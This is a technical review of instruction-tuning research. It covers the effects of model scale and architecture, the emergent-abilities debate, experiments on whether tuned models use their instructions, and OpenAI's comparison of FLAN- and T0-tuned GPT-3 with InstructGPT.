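| Encoder-decoder | Continue text | 41.7 | 45.8 |
| Encoder-decoder | Fill gaps | | 60.6 |

Three cells are empty because a model that has only learned to fill gaps is not suited to answering prompts directly.

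The first row matters most for FLAN. The model in that row has the same type of architecture and pretraining task as FLAN and is smaller than FLAN's 8-billion-parameter version, yet tuning raised its score by 9 points. A decoder-only model trained to continue text can therefore benefit from multitask instruction tuning well below 68 billion parameters.

Before tuning, this model was barely better than guessing on T0's prompts, so tuning could hardly have lowered its score. Wang, Roberts and colleagues also ran a second test on about 30 datasets, with prompts that imitate the ones OpenAI had adjusted to suit GPT-3. Here, the untuned causal decoder averaged 44.2%, about 11 points above guessing. Tuning could have lowered this score noticeably, but raised it to 50.4%. T0's training mixture includes three of these datasets, which may account for part of the increase.

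The table also shows that Sanh and colleagues were partly right about why T0 did so well. Pretraining the encoder-decoder to fill gaps worked much better than pretraining it to continue text (60.6 against 45.8), but gap-filling made little difference to the non-causal decoder and was slightly worse for the causal one. The advantage came from combining gap-filling with an encoder-decoder, which had the lowest score of all without it. This helps explain why T0 could match a much larger FLAN, but not why tuning made an 8-billion-parameter FLAN worse.

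A decoder can get some of the same advantage after ordinary pretraining. The researchers took the causal decoder from the first row, let it use the whole prompt, and trained it to fill gaps for another 51 billion tokens before tuning. It scored 54.9, while a version trained to continue text as before for those 51 billion tokens scored 52.1. Letting the model use the whole prompt only during tuning, without gap-filling, made no real difference (52.0).

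### Newer small models

More recent experiments on architecture gave different results. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, trained both types at Google DeepMind in five sizes from about 150 million to 8 billion parameters. They pretrained all the models to continue text, using about 1.6 trillion tokens, and then tuned them on the Flan 2022 collection. Before tuning, the encoder-decoders did much worse than the decoder-only models on zero-shot and few-shot prompts. After tuning, they matched the decoder-only models at every size and sometimes beat them.

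This conflicts with the 2022 table, in which the encoder-decoder trained to continue text gained the least from tuning. The results on attention also differ. Letting decoders use the whole prompt during tuning improved performance substantially for Zhang and colleagues, but it did not help in the earlier study by Wang, Roberts and colleagues. The 2025 models had almost ten times as much pretraining text, a much larger collection of tasks and 19 times as many tuning steps. Any of these might have helped the models adapt, but neither study varied them separately.

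Zhang and colleagues' results do not settle whether small decoders gain on unseen tasks. The researchers average over 13 tasks, some of which are in the Flan 2022 collection, and report the best result from each tuning run, so their scores partly measure ordinary supervised learning. The study does show that models ranked very differently before and after tuning, so a small model's zero-shot score before tuning is a poor guide to how well it can perform afterward.

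The study also found that the choice of test can favor one architecture. The encoder-decoders did much better on ANLI, and the decoders did better on ARC, a set of school science questions. T0's 11 test datasets include all three rounds of ANLI but not ARC, whereas FLAN's scale experiment used both. Some of the apparent difference between FLAN and T0 may therefore come from the datasets used to test them.

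A small decoder's results also depend on which examples it trains on. In *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) drew 36 training sets of 20,000 examples each from a pool of instruction data and used them to tune the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. The sets differed in coverage, meaning how many kinds of request they included, and in depth, an estimate of how much the model could learn from each example. Together, the two measures explained over 70% of the variation in the tuned models' loss. The test examples came from the same pool, so this is not evidence about new tasks. But it does suggest that a poor result from one collection is weak evidence of what other data could do for a model of that size.

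### What else could explain FLAN's losses

The closest match to the 8-billion-parameter FLAN is Wang, Roberts and colleagues' causal decoder. The table sets out how the two experiments differ.

| | FLAN, 8 billion | Causal decoder, 4.8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Training datasets | About 40 | 39 |
| Tokens used in tuning | About 246 million | About 13 billion |
| Learning rate | 0.00003 | 0.001 |
| Dropout in tuning | Not stated | 0.1 |
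| Held-out tasks | Inference, commonsense, closed-book questions | Inference, coreference, sentence completion, word sense |
| Effect of tuning | Worse | Better |

Neither the number of tasks nor few-shot prompts in the training mixture can explain the difference, because both groups used almost the same number of tasks and trained on zero-shot prompts. More tasks and few-shot prompts were later useful in Flan 2022, but a small model can evidently gain without them.

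Varied wording is also unlikely to fully explain the difference between FLAN's and T0's results. Even with a single prompt per dataset, the 11-billion-parameter T0 gained 14 points over its base model. FLAN's ten templates may be less varied than T0's prompts, but that seems unlikely to turn a gain of that size into a loss. Tuning a small decoder separately on FLAN's templates and on T0's prompts would settle the question, but none of these studies did so.

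The baseline may be more important. In their main results, Wei and colleagues gave the untuned model GPT-3's prompts, because it could not handle FLAN's instructions. If they did the same in the scale experiment, tuning had to make a small model do better with plain instructions than it had done untuned with prompts designed for a base model. T0's untuned model received the same prompts as the tuned one, which made it an easier baseline to beat. Wang, Roberts and colleagues found that GPT-3's prompts worked better than the average T0 prompt for all their models, especially untuned causal decoders. The difference in baselines could therefore make tuning look less helpful in FLAN's experiment than in T0's, even if it had the same effect on both models. It can't fully explain the difference in results, however, because the 4.8-billion-parameter decoder also improved when it had GPT-3-style prompts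 both before and after tuning.

FLAN and T0 also differ slightly in scoring. Both use rank classification when there is a list of possible answers, and all of T0's held-out datasets have one. Two of FLAN's closed-book datasets, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, require the model to generate the answer. Tuning can teach a model the form of the answer, but a model with 422 million parameters may not have stored many of the facts. This might explain why small models gained little on those datasets, though not why their overall performance fell.

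The remaining differences are in the training settings. The causal decoder saw about 50 times as much text during tuning as FLAN did, at a learning rate more than 30 times as high. It also used dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network at each step so that the model can't rely too much on any one part. Wang, Roberts and colleagues repeated the tuning without dropout and found significantly worse performance on held-out tasks for every combination of architecture and pretraining. Wei and colleagues don't list a dropout rate among FLAN's tuning settings. If they used none, their small models may have fitted the training tasks too closely, which would look much like a shortage of capacity. Dropout is the only one of these settings whose effect researchers have isolated, but they measured it on T0's data, not FLAN's.

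Together, these experiments rule out a general threshold between 8 and 68 billion parameters, but FLAN's particular combination of data, settings and tests may still need a large model.

### The debate over emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues wrote that the improvements from instruction tuning "emerge only with sufficient model scale". In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues define an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that no one could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They include FLAN's result among their examples, but note that T0 had since achieved something similar with smaller encoder-decoder models.

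Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many such jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model earns credit only if it gets all five tokens of an answer right. If its chance of getting each token right rises steadily with size, from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, so steady improvement can look like a sudden jump in the score.

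This argument applies less directly to FLAN. The examples in the debate mostly concern how scores change as models get larger, whereas FLAN's experiment compares tuned and untuned models of the same size using the same kind of score. A strict metric could hide a small gain from tuning, but the score would then normally stay the same, and Wei and colleagues found that it fell. The scoring method could still have contributed to the drop, because rank classification records only which answer is most probable. A tuned model might give the right answers more probability on average and yet rank them first less often. Comparing the probabilities before and after tuning would show whether this happened, but Wei and colleagues report only the scores.

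For instruction tuning, the better objection to emergence is that other researchers found gains in smaller models. An ability that appears at 3 billion parameters with one method and at 68 billion with another depends on the method as well as on size. The apparent jump in FLAN's results may also be partly due to the wide gap between the sizes tested. If the effect of tuning changed gradually from harmful to helpful between 8 and 68 billion parameters, the results would not show it, because none of the five models tested was between those sizes.

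The 2021 result still appears in teaching material without these qualifications. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026), lecture notes based on a university course, reports that tuning improved generalization at 68 and 137 billion parameters and reduced it at 8 billion or fewer, and gives the capacity explanation. This summarizes FLAN's experiment accurately. But the notes don't mention the gains in smaller models, most of them published by early 2023, so a student could easily take the result as a rule about all small models.

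## Checking whether the model uses the instruction

A tuned model can do well on a new task in at least two ways. It may have learned to infer the task from the instruction. Or it may guess the task from the input and give the kind of answer that is common in these collections, such as "yes", "no" or a short phrase. For example, a premise followed by a hypothesis looks like an inference problem even without an instruction. High scores on held-out tasks fit either explanation.

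Whether a model uses the instruction or infers the task from the input matters most when someone wants an unusual task done on a familiar kind of text, because a model that relies on the input will do the usual task instead. To test this, researchers remove, scramble or replace the instruction and measure how much the score changes.

### Training without instructions

Wei and colleagues tested whether FLAN's gains came entirely from training on many tasks, with the instructions adding nothing. They trained two more versions of the model. One received only inputs and answers, so "The dog runs." came with its French translation but no request to translate. The other received a label before each input that named the task and dataset, such as "Translation: WMT'14 to French". Both versions did substantially worse than FLAN on four held-out clusters.

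This is weaker evidence than it looks. The version trained on bare inputs received FLAN's instructions at test time, because otherwise it could not have known what to do, but its tuning data contained nothing like them. Wei and colleagues tested the version trained on labels with both labels and instructions, but the label of a new dataset contains little information about the task. So training with instructions helps, but the experiment doesn't show which information in them the model uses.

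Mishra and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with BART, because each version of the model was trained and tested on the same format. On the random split of Natural Instructions, BART scored 13 ROUGE-L without instructions and 32 with full instructions. The gain was similar or larger on some harder or narrower splits, such as QASC's question-writing task, where the score rose from 20 to 56.

The Natural Instructions experiments also varied the number of training tasks and tested BART on six others, one from each category. BART improved as the number of training tasks grew when it was given instructions, but extra tasks had no tangible benefit without them. BART must therefore have used something in the instructions, because training that only taught it to write well-formed answers should have helped a little in both cases. It may have used only enough to recognize which kind of answer to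 write, which a model often cannot tell without instructions. For example, a science fact from QASC could call for a question, a topic word or a second fact.

### The value of each part

Mishra and colleagues also trained BART with different combinations of the fields in their schema. The table gives ROUGE-L scores for three of the six categories and the average for all six.

| What BART receives with the input | Writing questions | Classification | Making small changes to a text | Average |
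|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26 | 0 | 33 | 13 |
| One-sentence prompt | 27 | 7 | 34 | 20 |
| Prompt and definition | 35 | 50 | 36 | 30 |
| Prompt and things to avoid | 33 | 4 | 58 | 25 |
| Prompt and positive examples | 53 | 14 | 17 | 23 |
| Prompt, definition and positive examples | 51 | 56 | 37 | 33 |
| Full instructions | 46 | 52 | 35 | 32 |

Adding the definition to the prompt raised the classification score from 7 to 50, while adding examples raised the score for writing questions from 27 to 53. Mishra and colleagues suggest that a model can imitate a few sample questions, but that a few examples rarely show where one class ends and another begins. In several cases, these results matched the judgments of people who rated the parts of the instructions. The raters found classification tasks unclear without the definition. They also considered the "things to avoid" field critical for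 tasks that make small changes to a text, and adding it raised BART's score on those tasks from 34 to 58.

Each category had only two test tasks, so a single task could account for much of a difference. The classification result also fits both explanations. Guessing among the allowed labels would normally score far above 7, so BART probably wasn't producing valid labels most of the time. The definition may have helped mainly by supplying those labels.

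Wang and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Super-NaturalInstructions with a 3-billion-parameter T5, and also tested each model on formats it had not trained on. The table's rows give the training format and its columns give the test format. A task name is a short string made from the dataset's name and the task category.

| Trained on | Tested on task name | Tested on definition | Tested on two examples | Tested on definition and two examples |
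|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task name | 21.2 | 33.3 | 23.0 | 33.7 |
| Definition | 17.3 | 45.0 | 36.4 | 46.4 |
| Two examples | 12.7 | 22.4 | 49.3 | 52.3 |
| Definition and two examples | 12.4 | 42.1 | 49.0 | 54.3 |

The model trained on definitions scored 45.0 when given a definition, 36.4 when given two examples instead, and 31.1 when given one example. The model trained on examples fell further, from 49.3 to 22.4, when given only a definition. Learning to use one kind of instruction evidently does not teach a model to use the other. A model trained on both performed well with either.

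The model trained on task names scored higher when given a definition (33.3) than when given a task name (21.2). It had seen no definitions in tuning, so some ability to use them probably came from pretraining. Training on definitions raised the score with definitions by almost 12 points.

When the prompt already contained two examples, adding a definition raised the score by 5 points, from 49.3 to 54.3. Two examples show the form of the answer but may not include every allowed label, so the gain could come from the definition's meaning or from further help with the form. Adding negative examples left the score at 54.3, and then adding explanations of the examples lowered it to 52.6.

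### Misleading and irrelevant instructions

Instead of removing the instruction, Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, replaced it with a wrong one. They wrote more than 30 templates for natural language inference, one of T0's held-out tasks, and ran their main tests on RTE. The templates fall into five groups:

- instructive, such as "Are we justified in saying that", followed by the hypothesis
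- moderately misleading, which ask for a related task, such as "Can that be paraphrased as"
- extremely misleading, which ask for an unrelated task, such as whether the text is sports news
- irrelevant, such as a remark that boiling bonito flakes too long makes the stock too strong
- null, which contain only the premise and hypothesis

The models always had to answer "yes" or "no", and Webson and Pavlick scored them by rank classification, so a model couldn't lose points for an answer in the wrong form. In most experiments, they fine-tuned the model on 4 to 256 labeled examples in one template to see how fast it learned. The exception was GPT-3, which received its examples in the prompt.

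Given labeled examples, every model did about as well with irrelevant templates as with instructive ones. The 3-billion-parameter T0 learned as fast from moderately misleading templates as from instructive ones, but more slowly from extremely misleading ones. The untuned T5 of the same size showed the opposite pattern, and GPT-3 did about equally well with all of these templates. Nearly every model did much worse with null templates.

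The zero-shot results are more relevant to instruction tuning, because the model has only the prompt to go on. Only the T0 models did much better than guessing. The smallest, with 3 billion parameters, did about as well with misleading or irrelevant templates as with instructive ones. The 11-billion-parameter T0 did better with instructive templates than with irrelevant or extremely misleading ones, but not better than with moderately misleading ones. T0++, which was trained on more datasets, did significantly better with instructive templates than with any other kind.

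Even T0++ scored higher with some bad prompts than it would have by following them. It scored 78% on RTE when the prompt asked whether the text was grammatically correct, the same as with "Are we justified in saying". All the sentences in RTE are grammatical, so a model that followed the instruction would always answer "yes" and score only 52.7%.

T0's training included paraphrase detection, but when given the paraphrase prompts, it seems to have done something closer to inference. Webson and Pavlick checked 30 RTE pairs by hand and found 17 in which the hypothesis followed from the premise, but only one in which it was a paraphrase. A model that detected paraphrases would therefore answer "no" almost every time and score about 50%.

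The choice of answer words mattered more than the choice of template. When Webson and Pavlick swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no", the median accuracy of ALBERT, a small baseline model, was 22.2 points lower after 32 examples. T0 also learned faster from a misleading template with "yes" and "no" as the answers than from a good one with "cat" and "dog". The good template did not explain what "cat" and "dog" meant, however, so this comparison is weaker evidence that T0 ignores instructions than it seems.

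The models responded to the text around the premise and hypothesis, but often not to its meaning. Webson and Pavlick reject the explanation that the models ignored their prompts, because null templates worked less well than the others.

### Learning the form of the answer

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, tested the format explanation directly by tuning the 770-million-parameter T5 on altered versions of Super-NaturalInstructions. They reduced the definitions of classification tasks to a list of the possible labels and deleted the definitions of other tasks. In a separate experiment, they kept the definitions but replaced the solved examples with ones whose answers had the right form but did not fit the input.

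Models trained and tested with the reduced definitions scored almost the same as models that used the originals. Wrong examples in training also worked almost as well as correct ones when there were at most 50 training examples per task, and slightly less well when there were 200 or more. Tuning on altered instructions of either kind could raise the ROUGE-L score from about 22 to about 46.

To see where such gains could come from, Kung and Peng compared the tuned model with random guessing among the allowed labels. Before tuning, only 27% of T5's answers to classification tasks were valid labels, and 12.8% were correct. After training on one example per task, 97% were valid and 43% were correct, about the same accuracy as random guessing (42.6%). Learning to produce a valid label could therefore account for nearly all of this gain. With 200 examples per task, accuracy rose to 52%, so the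 model had by then learned more than how to produce valid labels.

The same comparison helps explain T0's poor results on Super-NaturalInstructions. Only 65% of its answers to classification tasks were valid labels, and its accuracy was 34.0%, below random guessing. When Kung and Peng restricted T0 to the allowed labels, its accuracy rose to 51.3%, higher than the 47.1% their small version of Tk-Instruct scored under the same restriction. A score that depends on answer format can therefore understate a model's ability as well as overstate it.

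Kung and Peng's experiments don't show that instructions are useless. They altered one part of the instruction at a time, so a model with no definition still had two correct examples to learn from, and a model with a wrong example still had the full definition. They also retrained the model for each version. A retrained model can learn to rely on other clues, so a small drop in performance shows that those clues were good enough, not that the original model ignored the definition.

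Removing information only at test time is a more direct check of what an existing model relies on. Kung and Peng did this with Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA that others had tuned on text from an OpenAI model. Reducing the definitions lowered its ROUGE-L score on writing tasks from 44.4 to 34.8 and its classification accuracy from 45.1% to 41.7%. When they both trained and tested LLaMA with reduced definitions, it lost only about 3 points on each kind of task.

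### Which parts of a definition matter

In *Did You Read the Instructions?*, Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023) sorted the text of every definition in the English part of Super-NaturalInstructions into eight kinds of content, such as descriptions of the input, lists of labels and explanations of what each label means. They then retrained models with one or more kinds removed and tested them on 76 tasks held out from the collection's training portion. All the prompts also contained two solved examples.

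The table gives ROUGE-L scores for the 3-billion-parameter T5. The metadata version replaces the definition with a short form that gives the task's category, domain, type of reasoning and labels.

| Definition | Share of text kept | All tasks | Classification | Writing tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 53.6 | 70.8 | 41.2 |
| Without extra details about input and output | 56% | 52.2 | 66.7 | 40.6 |
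| Without any description of the input | 67% | 51.6 | 64.9 | 41.9 |
| Without any label information | 80% | 43.9 | 55.3 | 35.5 |
| Complete, but with words in random order | 100% | 48.6 | 64.1 | 37.3 |
| Metadata only | | 53.2 | 73.4 | 39.2 |
| None | 0% | 44.3 | 55.6 | 36.0 |

Label information makes up only about a fifth of the definitions' text, but definitions without it worked no better than no definition. Descriptions of the input mattered much less, perhaps because the prompt already contains the input. Shuffling the words removed about half of the benefit, so the model used both the words and their order.

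Label information includes the meanings of labels as well as their names, so this result is not strong support for the format explanation. Yin and colleagues separated the two by comparing tasks whose labels had appeared in the training tasks with tasks whose labels were new. For familiar labels, removing the list of labels made no difference, but removing the explanations of what they meant lowered the classification score by 13.2 points. For new labels, removing the list lowered the score by 15.9 points and removing the explanations lowered it by 6.1. Even when a model has been trained to answer "yes" or "no", its performance on a new task can still depend on being given the definition of "yes" for that task. These results are some of the best evidence that tuned models use the meaning of an instruction.

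Larger models also gained more from a complete definition, which added 1.5 points for the 400-million-parameter BART, 4.0 for the 770-million-parameter T5 and 9.4 for the 3-billion-parameter T5. Kung and Peng ran most of their experiments on the 770-million-parameter T5, which may be one reason they found so little use of definitions. Size can't be the whole explanation, since their 7-billion-parameter LLaMA also lost little when they kept only the labels.

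Shorter definitions could work just as well. Yin and colleagues wrote an algorithm that cuts phrases from a definition if this does not lower the model's score. It removed about 60% of the text, and the score of the largest T5 rose by about 3 points. They also replaced definitions with a fixed form for the input, action and output, and added a training stage to get the model used to the definitions' style. Together, the two changes raised scores on the 119 standard test tasks by 2.1 to 4.2 points, depending on the model.

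### Training on noisy instructions

The models in these experiments are small by current standards. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) tried milder damage on newer base models, Qwen-2.5 (7 and 72 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1 (8 and 70 billion). They trained the models on about 123,000 examples from Super-NaturalInstructions and two collections of more general requests. The share of instructions they damaged ranged from none to all. In each damaged instruction they deleted, shuffled, replaced, inserted or misspelled words, usually about a quarter of them, and they left the inputs and answers alone.

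Training on damaged instructions did little harm and sometimes helped. On MMLU, with five solved examples in the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 78.1 after training on clean instructions and 78.6 after training with every instruction damaged. When the researchers also damaged the test instructions, the model trained on clean instructions scored 71.4 and the one trained on damaged instructions scored 72.8. Alajrami and colleagues suggest that noise in the training instructions discourages a model from relying on particular wordings.

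These tests can't show that the models did not need to understand their training instructions. Most of the damaged instructions were still readable. The solved examples also reveal the task at test time, and the base models could already do it. The 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 65.8 on MMLU before tuning, 65.8 after clean tuning and 66.0 after fully noisy tuning. Because tuning on good instructions didn't change this score, the score can't show whether bad instructions are worse.

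A harsher version of the experiment has the same problem. Alajrami and colleagues trained the same Llama on a single dataset after shuffling all the words in every instruction. It scored 62.3 on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 60.9 when trained on clean instructions, but both scores were below the untuned model's 65.8.

### How much an instruction determines its answer

One reason a model might ignore instructions is that the input alone often makes the target answer likely in the training data, so also using the instruction improves the model's predictions very little.

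Kadasi, Upperwal and Singh (2026), in *Task-Specificity Score*, measure this for individual training examples. For an instruction I, input x and answer y, they have a language model write K other instructions that someone might plausibly give for the same input, without showing it the answer. A second, frozen model then gives the probability of y under each instruction. The score is

TSS = log p(y | I, x) − log [ (1/K) Σₖ p(y | Iₖ, x) ]

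where I₁ to I_K are the alternatives. It compares the answer's probability under the real instruction with its average probability under the others. As an invented example, suppose the real instruction gives the answer a probability of 0.4. If the average under the alternatives is 0.2, the score is log 2, or about 0.7, and the instruction adds little. If the average is 0.02, the score is log 20, or about 3.0, and the answer depends heavily on the instruction.

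If the alternative instructions are implausible or all ask for very different things, the score will make almost any answer seem to depend on the real instruction. Kadasi and colleagues therefore also tried a version that compares the real instruction with those most easily confused with it and gives some credit for the answer's overall likelihood.

They used four alternatives per example to select training data from three instruction collections, one of them a part of Natural Instructions. They then tuned three base models of about a billion parameters or less. When they kept 5% of the data, the best method beat a random 5% in eight of the nine combinations of model and collection, and in all eight the best method was a version of their score. The average gain was 0.7 points on the sum of four benchmark percentages, or less than 0.2 points per benchmark. They also picked the best method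 for each combination after seeing the results, which favors the methods over a single random sample. So there is only weak evidence so far that selecting such examples improves a model. The benchmarks measure knowledge and reasoning, not whether the tuned model makes more use of its instructions.

### Instructions that conflict with a familiar task

A direct test is to ask for something that the input does not suggest. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) gave instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 models familiar problems with either the usual instruction or a conflicting one. The conflicting instruction asked for a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, the opposite sentiment of a text, or twice the answer to an arithmetic problem. Farajidizaji and Raina averaged the results over three wordings of each instruction.

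Their main measure is a failure rate, the share of problems the model solves under the usual instruction for which it still gives the usual answer under the conflicting one. It counts only solved problems because a model that can't do the task would often give a different answer by accident and appear to comply.

The table gives these rates as percentages for one dataset of each kind, along with the usual accuracy on RACE's middle-school questions.

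| Parameters | Usual accuracy on RACE | Failure rate on RACE | Failure rate on movie reviews | Failure rate on arithmetic (MultiArith) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 70.2 | 95.7 | 93.6 | 60.7 |
| 2 billion | 81.1 | 98.0 | 84.1 | 21.5 |
| 4 billion | 90.6 | 80.7 | 36.8 | 19.9 |
| 9 billion | 92.8 | 25.1 | 49.9 | 5.2 |
| 27 billion | 95.0 | 4.2 | 8.6 | 17.7 |

On RACE, the two smallest models almost always chose the correct option when told to choose a wrong one, while the largest rarely did. The trend was less regular on other tasks. On movie reviews, the 9-billion-parameter model's rate of doing this varied so much with the wording (a standard deviation of 37 points) that the average is a poor guide to any one prompt. On MultiArith, the largest model failed to follow the instruction more often than the next largest. The two smallest models solved fewer than 10% of the 180 problems,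 so their rates are based on only 10 to 20 problems.

These models went through Qwen's own post-training, so the results don't isolate the effect of templated tasks. But templated tasks could easily encourage the same habit. Most of them ask for the correct answer, so a model trained on them seldom has to check whether the user wants it. Natural Instructions is a partial exception, because some of its tasks ask for a wrong answer.

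A failure may also mean that the model processed the instruction but couldn't carry it out, especially since the researchers turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning. Farajidizaji and Raina acknowledge that their measure can't identify the cause of a failure.

### How to check a model

These experiments suggest a test that anyone with a model and about 200 labeled examples can run:

1. Choose a task that the model does well, with inputs that could also serve for another task. Leave solved examples out of the prompt, because they can replace the instruction.
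2. Write at least three wordings of the normal instruction and record the accuracy for each.
3. Run the same inputs with the instruction blank, with its words shuffled, and with an instruction that asks for a different answer.
4. Score every version on the same list of allowed answers, so that changes in format don't affect the comparison. Work out what random guessing would score.
5. For the conflicting instruction, compute the failure rate on the inputs that the model got right under the normal one.

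The following numbers are invented. Suppose two models label 200 movie reviews as positive or negative, and the conflicting instruction asks for the opposite label. Accuracy is always the share of labels that match the true sentiment.

| Instruction | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 92% | 92% |
| Blank | 90% | 61% |
| Shuffled | 91% | 88% |
| Conflicting | 89% | 11% |
| Failure rate under the conflicting instruction | 95% (175 of 184) | 8% (14 of 184) |

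The two models look the same with the normal instruction. Model A's answers hardly change when the instruction is changed or removed, so it is probably working from the review and the list of labels. Model B gets much worse without an instruction and usually reverses its answer when asked to, so it must be using the instruction.

The shuffled version is the least informative, because "positive", "negative" and "review" are still in the prompt and may be enough to identify the task. A high score with a blank instruction is not necessarily a fault, since a person could guess the task from the review and the two labels. The conflicting instruction distinguishes the models best, but a high failure rate calls for a second test that adds a solved example of the reversal to the prompt. If the model then gives the opposite label, it can do the reversed task, and the problem is how it uses the written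 instruction.

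## Comparing helpfulness with assistants trained on human feedback

A model can follow instructions well on research tasks and still be a poor assistant, because few people ask an assistant to label pairs of sentences. In early 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tested how well templated tasks prepare a model for customers' requests. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN's data and on T0's, then had people compare the answers with InstructGPT's. People preferred InstructGPT's answers by a wide margin. But the test used prompts from InstructGPT's own customers and judgments from its own labelers, so the result needs checking against work by other groups.

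### OpenAI's comparison

All the models in this test started from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, so the base model can't explain the differences between them. For T0, Ouyang and colleagues used the data of T0++, the version with the most datasets. It had 96 million examples, compared with FLAN's 1.2 million, so they cut it to about a million to make the two comparable.

To decide when to stop training, they used InstructGPT's reward model, which predicts what labelers prefer, to score answers to a validation set of customer prompts, and kept the highest-scoring version of each model. Both versions had trained on 896,000 examples. The FLAN model's score had leveled off after about 400,000, so the researchers thought longer training was unlikely to help.

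Labelers compared two models' answers to prompts from customers who had contributed no training data. The table gives the share of comparisons in which they preferred the first model.

| First model | Second model | First preferred |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | GPT-3 | 85% (± 3) |
| InstructGPT | GPT-3 tuned on T0 data | 79% (± 4) |
| InstructGPT | GPT-3 tuned on FLAN data | 78% (± 4) |
| InstructGPT | GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt | 71% (± 4) |
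| InstructGPT | Demonstration-tuned GPT-3 | 73.4% (± 2) |
| GPT-3 tuned on FLAN data | Demonstration-tuned GPT-3 | 29.8% (± 2) |
| GPT-3 tuned on T0 data | Demonstration-tuned GPT-3 | 26.8% (± 2) |

Labelers also rated each answer from 1 to 7. The FLAN and T0 models scored higher than plain GPT-3, about the same as GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt, and lower than the model fine-tuned on demonstrations.

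The "well-chosen prompt" was a short text with some solved examples, placed before the customer's request. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for good prompts, and they used the one that the reward model scored highest. On these requests, the prompt improved GPT-3 about as much as training on almost a million templated examples.

### How much of the gap comes before reinforcement learning

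The demonstration-tuned model helps show where InstructGPT's advantage comes from, because it was trained without reinforcement learning, only on answers that people had written to about 13,000 prompts. Labelers still preferred it to the FLAN model about 70% of the time, although the FLAN model was trained on nearly 70 times as many different examples.

Ouyang and colleagues describe the FLAN and T0 models as "slightly worse" than the demonstration-tuned model. That understates the gap, since the demonstration-tuned model beat them about 70% of the time, close to the 73% rate at which InstructGPT beat the demonstration-tuned model.

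Converting the percentages to odds gives a rough way to divide the gap. Labelers preferred the demonstration-tuned model to the FLAN model by 2.4 to 1, and InstructGPT to the demonstration-tuned model by 2.8 to 1. The logarithms of these odds can be added, and on that scale about 46% of the gap between the FLAN model and InstructGPT lies between FLAN data and demonstrations, and about 54% between demonstrations and InstructGPT. With T0 in place of FLAN, the two steps are almost equal.

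This division is only approximate. If preferences combined exactly this way, the odds would multiply to 6.5 to 1, and labelers would have preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 87% of the time. In the direct comparison, they preferred it 78% of the time.

Reinforcement learning may not account for all of InstructGPT's gain over the demonstration-tuned model. That stage also added rankings for about 33,000 prompts and another 31,000 customer prompts for training, so InstructGPT's training drew on far more customer requests. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of these extra prompts, but it does show that a large part of InstructGPT's lead over models trained on templated tasks came from supervised learning on different data.

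### What customers asked for

Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons for the poor results of FLAN and T0. One is that researchers build public datasets around tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering, whereas customers mostly wanted something else. OpenAI's contractors sorted the prompts used for the reward model by type:

| Type of request | Share of prompts |
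|---|---|
| Generation (writing a new text) | 45.6% |
| Open question answering | 12.4% |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% |
| Chat | 8.4% |
| Rewriting | 6.6% |
| Summarization | 4.2% |
| Classification | 3.5% |
| Other | 3.5% |
| Question answering from a given text | 2.6% |
| Extracting information | 1.9% |

Classification and the two kinds of question answering make up about 18% of the prompts, while generation and brainstorming make up about 57%. The researchers wrote examples of the second group in the style of real prompts, including a request for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career and a request for a story in which a bear befriends a seal at the beach.

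OpenAI's other reason is that the inputs in public datasets lack variety. A dataset of movie reviews may contain thousands of examples, but every input is a movie review. In its own collection, OpenAI removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt and took at most 200 from any one user, which kept a few heavy users from dominating it.

Both reasons are plausible, but this experiment doesn't test either. If labelers had no preference between InstructGPT and the FLAN model on the 18% of requests that resemble FLAN's tasks, InstructGPT would have needed to win about 84% of the rest to reach 78% overall. That could well have happened, but Ouyang and colleagues don't break down the preferences by type of request. In the peer-reviewed version of their paper, they say only that the mismatch in tasks is part of the explanation.

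### Whether the comparison was fair

The test prompts came from the same source as InstructGPT's training prompts. Customers had typed them into a web page where they could try early versions of InstructGPT tuned on demonstrations. InstructGPT, unlike the FLAN and T0 models, had therefore trained on the kind of request in the test. Tk-Instruct had a similar advantage in the academic test where it beat InstructGPT, because Wang and colleagues had trained it on tasks in the test's format.

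The judges in OpenAI's main evaluations also came from the team of about 40 contractors who had written the demonstrations and ranked the outputs used to train InstructGPT. To check for bias, Ouyang and colleagues hired other labelers who had produced no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. The researchers also tried prompts that customers had written for plain GPT-3, with similar results. They report both checks for GPT-3 and OpenAI's own tuned models, but not for the FLAN and T0 versions.

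Under the written guidelines, labelers were to look for helpful, truthful and harmless answers. In the final evaluation, they were to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness in most cases. For borderline cases, they were to ask which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. A correct one-word answer can still lose by that standard. This is a reasonable way to judge an assistant, but FLAN and T0 had a different purpose.

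Some of OpenAI's choices helped the FLAN and T0 models. OpenAI selected versions of these models by reward-model score, as it did for the demonstration-tuned model, and this favored the versions most likely to please the labelers. It also used a much larger base model than T0's developers had.

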